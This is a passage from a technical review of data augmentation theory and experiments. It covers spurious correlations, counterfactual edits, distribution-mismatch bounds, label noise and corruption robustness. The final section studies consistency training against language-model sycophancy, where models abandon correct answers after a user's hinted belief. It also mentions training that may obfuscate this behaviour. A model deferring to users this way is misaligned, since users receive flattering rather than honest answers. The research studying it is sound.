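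Targeted augmentation requires knowing which features are spurious. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid this requirement. The method splits each image into spatial frequencies and blends their strengths with those of an image from the new domain, most heavily at the frequencies to which the model's loss is most sensitive. It then mixes in some of the other image's pixels. It scored 36.8 on the wildlife photographs, 96.4 on the tissue images and 40.7 on the bird calls, higher than the targeted augmentations of Gao and colleagues on all three.

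The comparison is uneven because D-GAP uses unlabelled examples from the new domains, and its starting model already reached 91.4 on the tissue images before any augmentation. High sensitivity to a frequency doesn't prove that the frequency is spurious, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Blending pixels alone lowered the tissue result from 91.4 to 69.8, so mixing the wrong thing can make results much worse.

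### Copies that leave the correlation in place

Some augmentations alter an image without separating its correlated features. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) study handwritten digits whose colours or textures go with the digit in 95% of the training images but are unrelated to it in the test images. They prove that the correlation disappears in the augmented copies if the augmentation independently redraws the digit, the features correlated with it, or both. A copy with a new digit also gets a new label. CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another, does none of these because each patch still shows a digit in its usual colours.

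Their results show that the theoretical condition is not enough. The last column is for photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise hair colour:

| Training method | What the copies redraw | Digits in two colours | Textured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Repeating the uncorrelated examples | – | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| CutMix | Patches of the finished image | 32.0% | 16.6% | 91.1% |
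| Counterfactual generative network | Label feature and correlated features | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |
| CycleGAN | Correlated features | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| Conditional GAN | Label feature | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Conditional diffusion model | Label feature | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

The last four methods use image generators, and three of them usually did worse than no augmentation. The last two make the same intervention but differ by 45 points on the textured digits, so the quality of the generator mattered far more than the choice of intervention. Reddy and colleagues trained the conditional generators on training examples without the correlation, which a user who has no such examples could not do.

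Human annotators can also write incomplete sets of copies. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that judges whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether its author likes the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about the rest. The others are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about those they like. An annotator who sees a positive review will guess that its author likes the product and write a negative version. The neutral version, which a sarcastic author would have written had they liked the product, never appears among the copies of that review.

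Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the likeliest context never imposes more invariance than the full set of copies, and sometimes imposes less. In the review example, the missing invariance matters only if the training data contain no neutral reviews with the same content. If they did, the annotator would turn those reviews into positive ones, which would restore the link. They propose giving annotators several possible contexts, chosen according to how likely each is.

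Edits meant to change only a relevant feature can also change a misleading one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) finds this risk when a language model edits answers to train a reward model. It therefore adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, so that the reward model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, instead repeat the whole procedure and report that copies that start very noisy can become much cleaner over several rounds.

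Counterfactual edits are also useful for testing a trained model. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) swapped a single gender word in clinical notes and found that language models changed their answer about hypertension in 53.5% of cases. A correction applied while the model runs lowered this to 38.0% without needing counterfactual copies. Such figures need a baseline because, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*, every edit also changes the wording in incidental ways. Changing the patient's gender in a set of medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of a model's answers, but they argue that this alone does not show any special sensitivity to gender.

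The most direct recent test of causal copies is *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026), which uses chest X-rays. The researchers selected training images so that a patient's sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For each real image they added a synthetic one, with the opposite correlation, so that the combined data were balanced. They compared three kinds of edit. Deterministic edits change only the chosen variable, undirected edits also change whatever usually goes with it, and causal edits change the variable and only what it influences according to an assumed graph. The table gives the AUC with all the training labels available. The AUC is the probability, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50.

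| Share of training images that follow the correlation | No augmentation | Deterministic edits | Undirected edits | Causal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

The gains are modest, and no kind of edit is always best. Undirected edits that removed pleural effusion from an image also made the patient look younger, because older patients have the disease more often. This strengthened the link between age and disease. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested classifiers on images from another source, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without augmentation, 0.077 with undirected edits and 0.067 with causal edits.

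Causal editing depends on assuming the correct causal graph. In a separate experiment with coloured digits, reversing the graph's arrows made causal editing about as inaccurate as the worse of the other two methods.

When every training image followed the correlation, the classifier's AUC was 50.3 without augmentation and only 52.7 with causal edits. The generator's training data included no men with pleural effusion and no women without it, so the generator could not separate the visual features of the disease from those of the patient's sex.

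## What happens when the augmentation distribution is wrong?

An augmentation program seldom produces exactly the copies its user intended. Image generators leave artefacts, rewriting models omit symptoms, and nobody can list in advance every way a camera may fail. A small mistake in the distribution of copies has only a small effect on average error, but an attacker can use the same mistake to cause an error on every input.

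### What a wrong distribution can cost

Let Q\* be the distribution of labelled copies that the user wants, and let Q be the distribution that the program produces. Let d be their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of labelled copies. The distance d is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

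If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then for every classifier f,

|risk of f on Q − risk of f on Q\*| ≤ M · d

For the 0-1 loss, where M = 1, the risk is the probability that f mislabels an example, and this probability differs by at most d between Q and Q\*. For any other loss, the same argument applies to the probability that the loss exceeds a cut-off, and integrating over cut-offs from 0 to M gives the bound.

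Now let f minimise the risk on Q, and let g be any other candidate. Then

risk of f on Q\* ≤ risk of f on Q + M·d ≤ risk of g on Q + M·d ≤ risk of g on Q\* + 2M·d

Training on the wrong distribution therefore adds at most 2M·d to the risk on Q\*. If the program improves with more data so that d tends to zero, training on its copies is consistent for the risk on Q\*. If d stays fixed, an excess risk of up to 2M·d can remain however large the sample is.

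The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a learner must choose between a classifier that is right only on daytime photographs and one that is right only on nighttime photographs. If 50.1% of the training copies show daytime, it picks the daytime classifier. If the share should have been 48%, d is 0.501 − 0.48 = 0.021, and the choice raises the risk from 0.48 to 0.52. This increase of 0.04 is close to the largest possible increase, 2d = 0.042.

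### Adding generated images

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, apply this reasoning to classifiers that train on a mixture of real and generated images. For every real image there are α generated ones, so generated images make up a share α/(1+α) of the mixture. If the generator's distribution is at distance d from the real one, the mixture is at distance dα/(1+α), and the cost of the wrong distribution is at most

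2α/(1+α) · M · d

The full bound adds terms for the training error, the size of the training set, and how much the classifier and the generator change when one training image changes. The sample-size term is proportional to 1/√((1+α)n) for n real images, so generated images reduce it.

Nobody can compute d for images, but the gap between any classifier's error on real test images and its error on generated ones is a lower bound on d. Kua and Song took the largest gap among 36 classifiers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two of their four networks, with one added image per real image. Each generator was trained only on the classifier's training images.

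| Added images | Lower bound on d | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.85% | 82.52% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.77 | 93.38% | 82.55% |
| Denoising diffusion model | 0.10 | 94.51% | 86.32% |
| Score-based diffusion model | 0.03 | 94.44% | 86.76% |
| Flow matching | 0.06 | 94.31% | 86.90% |
| Altered real images | – | 95.11% | 85.77% |

At α = 1 the bound's penalty for distribution mismatch equals d, so for the variational autoencoder it is at least 0.77. Accuracy actually fell by 1.5 points for one network and not at all for the other. The bound is also too pessimistic about the good generators. With 45,000 real images and 95% confidence, doubling the training set lowers the sample-size term by about 0.0024, ignoring constants. The bound improves only if the generator is closer than that to the real distribution, and even the best one here is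 at least 0.03 away. ConvNeXt-V2 still gained more than four points.

Kua and Song therefore use the bound only to interpret trends. On five of their six data sets, generators with a larger lower bound on d tended to help less. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most accurate network gained least. This is consistent with the fact that a training set can lower a classifier's risk by at most the gap between that risk and the lowest risk in its family. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because they fixed the number of passes through the data, so larger sets meant more steps. With the same number of steps, altered real images gave ConvNeXt-V2 about three-quarters of the gain it got from the best generator.

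With fewer real images, adding images from the score-based model helped ConvNeXt-V2 more on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data, the network reached 61.0% without added images, 66.9% with altered real images and 71.0% with the score-based model. On CIFAR-100, the gain from the score-based model was only 2.4 points with a fifth of the data, compared with 9.5 points with all of it. One possible reason is that the generator is also trained on less data. When its training set shrank to a fifth, the lower bound for the score-based model on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.08 to 0.31, and the one for the denoising diffusion model on handwritten digits rose from 0.13 to 0.72.

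### Counting how far the copies are off

Total variation distance ignores the size of a mistake. If a generator reproduces every image perfectly except for making each one slightly too bright, its images may never coincide with real ones, and d is 1. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, use the Wasserstein-1 distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move on average. Let s be the generated share of the data and ε the Wasserstein-1 distance between real and generated examples of the same class, averaged over classes. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the input, then

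|risk on the mixture − risk on real data| ≤ s · L · ε

With s = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the two risks differ by at most 0.01, so minimising the wrong one leaves the right one at most 0.02 above its minimum. Besides the definition of the distance, the proof uses only the fact that moving an example by some amount changes its loss by at most L times that amount.

The condition on the loss excludes the 0-1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary. Abeykoon and colleagues also prove that the risk of any fixed classifier on the mixture approaches its risk on real data as the generator's error goes to zero. Extending this result to a learned classifier requires a single L that holds for the whole family of classifiers, and no such L exists if the networks can be arbitrarily steep.

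The theorem also assumes that the generated data have the same class proportions as the real data, but people often use generators to add examples of rare classes. Changing the proportions changes the risk even if every generated example is perfect. In experiments on data with rare classes, Abeykoon and colleagues found that one type of generator consistently came closer to the real distribution than another, but that this did not reliably improve classification. Older methods of oversampling the rare class often worked equally well.

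### Wrong labels on the originals

A copy inherits its original's label, including any mistake in it. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, bound how far the risk without augmentation can exceed the augmented risk. Apart from a term that shrinks like 1/√n, their bound is

2σ · (average label error) + σ · (average distance between copy and original)

where σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. More data reduces neither part. (The second part also requires that the prediction change no faster than the input, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee.) For augmentations that change labels too, such as mixup, they replace the distance by M√(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the augmented distribution from the original one. By a standard inequality, M√(2·KL) is never smaller than 2M·d, and it is infinite if the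 augmentation never produces some of the real examples.

Zheng and Teng conclude that augmentation amplifies uncertainty and that its risks outweigh its benefits. Their theorems do not establish this, because a larger upper bound on the error does not imply a larger error. The distance term penalises every movement, even one that leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat differs from the original in most of its pixels, but a classifier that recognises cats facing either way has the same loss on both.

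The effect of label noise depends on how the errors are distributed across inputs. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability 0.2, whatever the input. The total variation distance from the clean data is 0.2, so the basic bound allows an excess risk of up to 0.4. But the noisy risk of any classifier is 0.2 plus 0.6 times its clean risk, so both risks have the same minimisers and the noise causes no excess risk. If instead annotators always mislabel the same tenth of the inputs, the learner will reproduce their mistakes, and its excess risk will be 0.1. This may explain a pattern in 2022 experiments that Zheng and Teng discuss. Augmentation helped substantially even when 80% of the labels were wrong, provided the errors were symmetric or followed a fixed pattern between classes. It helped little, and sometimes did harm, when the errors depended on the content of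 the input.

### Why the bound does not cover attacks

In the two-point example, the copies are uniform within 0.5 of −1 and +1. Suppose the program never produces copies of +1 between 0.5 and 0.51, or copies of −1 between −0.51 and −0.5. This drops 1% of the copies, so d is 0.01 and no classifier's augmented risk changes by more than 0.01M. A classifier that is wrong on exactly these two intervals has zero risk on the remaining copies and a risk of 0.01 on the full set. Its worst-case risk is 1, because an attacker can move each input into the interval where it is misclassified.

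The ratio bound for random perturbations shows when a small mistake stays harmless. If any classifier that errs within the attacker's reach errs on at least a fraction c of the intended copies, then for the 0-1 loss

worst-case risk ≤ (risk on the copies produced + d) / c

For thresholds with augmented copies up to 0.5 away and attacks up to 0.4 away, c is 0.1, and dropping 1% of the copies adds at most 0.1 to the bound. The mistake d therefore has to be small compared with c, which was below 10⁻²² in the 100-dimensional example.

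A changed environment can have the same effect as an attacker. If 1% of the intended copies show night scenes and the program omits them, the average error hardly changes, but the classifier may fail on every photograph from a camera used only at night.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

For fog or a change of lighting, no formula describes the perturbation set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn one from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. They train a generator g that takes x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered input. The learned set S(x) contains g(z, x) for every z of length at most ε. They propose a separate condition for each way of using the set:

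- For worst-case training, the set must contain a close match to the real alteration. This is the necessary subset property: some x′ in S(x) lies within a small distance δ of x̃.
- For random sampling, the real alteration must also be likely. This is the sufficient likelihood property: if z is random, the average probability density that the model gives to x̃ is above a chosen level.

A set can easily meet the condition for worst-case training and fail the one for sampling, because one matching member is enough for a search, but random sampling may never draw it. The condition for worst-case training also doesn't restrict what else the set contains, so the set of all images satisfies it perfectly, even though no classifier could be robust to that set. A classifier that is right at x′ can still be wrong at x̃ unless its predictions are stable over the distance δ.

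Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties if it reaches a good value of its training objective. This type of generator learns to reconstruct x̃ from x and z. For worst-case use, the approximation error δ tends to zero as the objective approaches its theoretical limit, but they note that such models may not reach that limit in practice. For random sampling, the guarantee is much weaker because the bound has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the radius and with the remaining training error.

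They learned a set from 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and fog, and then trained classifiers on it. The last column gives accuracy on the worst member of the learned set that a search could find, within a radius that includes three-quarters of the observed corruptions.

| Training method | Unaltered images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst member found |
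|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| On the worst members of the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| Against small changes to every pixel | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

Training on random draws and training on worst members gave almost the same average accuracy, and the two methods differed only when tested by the search for worst members. That search used the same learned set as the training, so the last column favours these two methods. The column also gives little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can produce a kind of fog that the 12 corruptions did not include.

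In one experiment, the task was to label the materials in photographs of rooms under 25 kinds of lighting. Training directly on the real lighting variations gave higher average accuracy than adversarial training on the learned set (45.2% against 41.7%), but lower accuracy under the worst lighting found (27.1% against 35.4%).

### Corruptions that were absent from training

The three new corruptions in that experiment came from the same broad categories as the other 12. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied how much such similarity matters. They formed an augmentation scheme from each of the 512 subsets of nine basic image transformations, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme, and tested it on 15 standard corruptions.

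To measure similarity, the paper describes each transformation by the average change it causes in the internal features of a separately trained network. The minimal sample distance between a scheme and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme. The rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. The distance between the scheme's average and the corruption's average predicted the error poorly.

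Another experiment shows that the nearest sample matters more than the average. Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, and tested on impulse noise alone. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. A mixture with very little impulse noise is far from the test distribution in total variation, so the stability bound allows a large error. The network needed only a few copies with impulse noise, which fits the earlier theorems about coverage better than it fits the stability bound.

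They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the standard ones, adjusting the severity so that both sets were equally hard for a network trained without special augmentation. The table gives test errors.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | CIFAR-10, new corruptions | ImageNet, standard corruptions | ImageNet, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
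| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image. On ImageNet it reduced the error by 8.8 points on the standard corruptions, several of which are types of noise, but by only 1.1 points on the new ones. AugMix, which blends several chains of transformations, kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions, so these were not simply harder.

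Similarity to the test corruptions is still an incomplete explanation. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared several measurable properties of networks, including ordinary accuracy and sensitivity to changes at different spatial frequencies. None consistently explained accuracy on shifted images. The paper did not test minimal sample distance, which also requires knowing the corruption in advance.

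### Copies close to the original

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose a condition that does not mention the test data. The augmentation must give positive density to every point in some ball around each original. They argue that low loss throughout such a ball makes the training loss flat, meaning that small changes to the network's parameters hardly raise it, and they derive a bound on the risk under a new distribution T:

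risk on T < training error on the copies + distance between the original data and T + a term that shrinks as the ball grows

The distance is again the total variation between T and the original data, not between T and the copies. Choosing copies that resemble T therefore doesn't reduce this distance, although Mintun and colleagues found that such copies help. If an attacker alters every image slightly, the distance can be 1, and the bound then places no useful limit on the error rate.

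Yoo and Yoon measured how many copies lie close to the original and then trained networks with five augmentation methods. These are their figures for CIFAR-100, where the last two columns are for attacks that limit the overall length of the change or the change to any single pixel value:

| Augmentation | Copies within distance 0.5 | Error, corruptions | Error, attack limited by length | Error, attack limited per pixel value |
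|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 42.6% | 92.8% | 99.7% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 46.6% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% | 90.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 62.3% | 98.4% | 99.99% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 70.9% | 99.7% | 99.98% |

The three methods with more close copies did better on corruptions than the two with almost none. Yoo and Yoon add that denser coverage brings larger gains, but PixMix had the lowest errors despite having very few close copies. They also test the condition only partly, because they measure how far copies are from the original but not whether the copies surround it. In 3,072 dimensions, copies can lie close to an image and still leave nearly every direction uncovered. This is consistent with the last column, where the attack succeeded almost every time whatever the augmentation.

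The ranking was different on a benchmark that tests networks on image styles absent from training. StyleAug had the highest accuracy there, 83.7%, compared with 79.8% without augmentation. DeepAugment reached only 64.4%, although it produces about as many close copies as AugMix on ImageNet photographs. StyleAug varies image style, so its success on this benchmark is consistent with the finding that copies should resemble the test data.

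### Language models and new kinds of cue

Language models often change a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training adds such hints to plain prompts to make the altered copies. In the version that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) calls bias-augmented, the model first answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer when the hint is present. Irpan and colleagues found that matching the model's internal activations instead of its answers reduced sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's beliefs, equally well.

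Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how far these gains carry over to kinds of cue not used in training. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with one kind of cue, a suggested answer placed before the question. They used four training methods, one each for matching output text, activations, attention patterns and the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer. The tests added five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading worked examples.

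Every method made the models follow the trained cue less. On Gemma, matching text or rates removed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers that the cue caused, and the other two methods removed about half. The effect on the five new kinds of cue was weaker. Matching text barely changed how often Llama followed them. Matching rates carried over best, but on Gemma much of that advantage came from a tendency to answer D, which the model did on 54% of questions without a cue. This tendency makes a model appear to resist any cue that points to another letter.

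The cue's position mattered more than its wording. When the cue came first, as in training, every method removed between 80% and 100% of the effect of the trained kind of cue. When it came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14% to 28%. New wordings of the cue lost about as much influence as familiar ones when they came before the options. The main exception was Llama trained to match rates, where the effect of training depended much less on position. Training with cues in several positions changed where the protection worked, so a user can protect against cues in more positions by varying where the cue appears in the copies.

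The models also stopped following correct cues. On questions that a model had answered wrongly without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as incorrect ones. This happened because a model that ignores every cue minimises the training objective. It is a failure if the user wants the model to benefit from hints that happen to be true, but not if the user wants it to disregard unsupported hints.

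The copies can carry wrong labels too, since the training target is the model's own answer. Of the 239 training questions whose cue named the correct option, Gemma's target disagreed with the cue, and was therefore wrong, on 144, and Llama's on 114. Gupta and colleagues tried making the targets depend on whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the protection against wrong cues without teaching the models to tell right cues from wrong ones.
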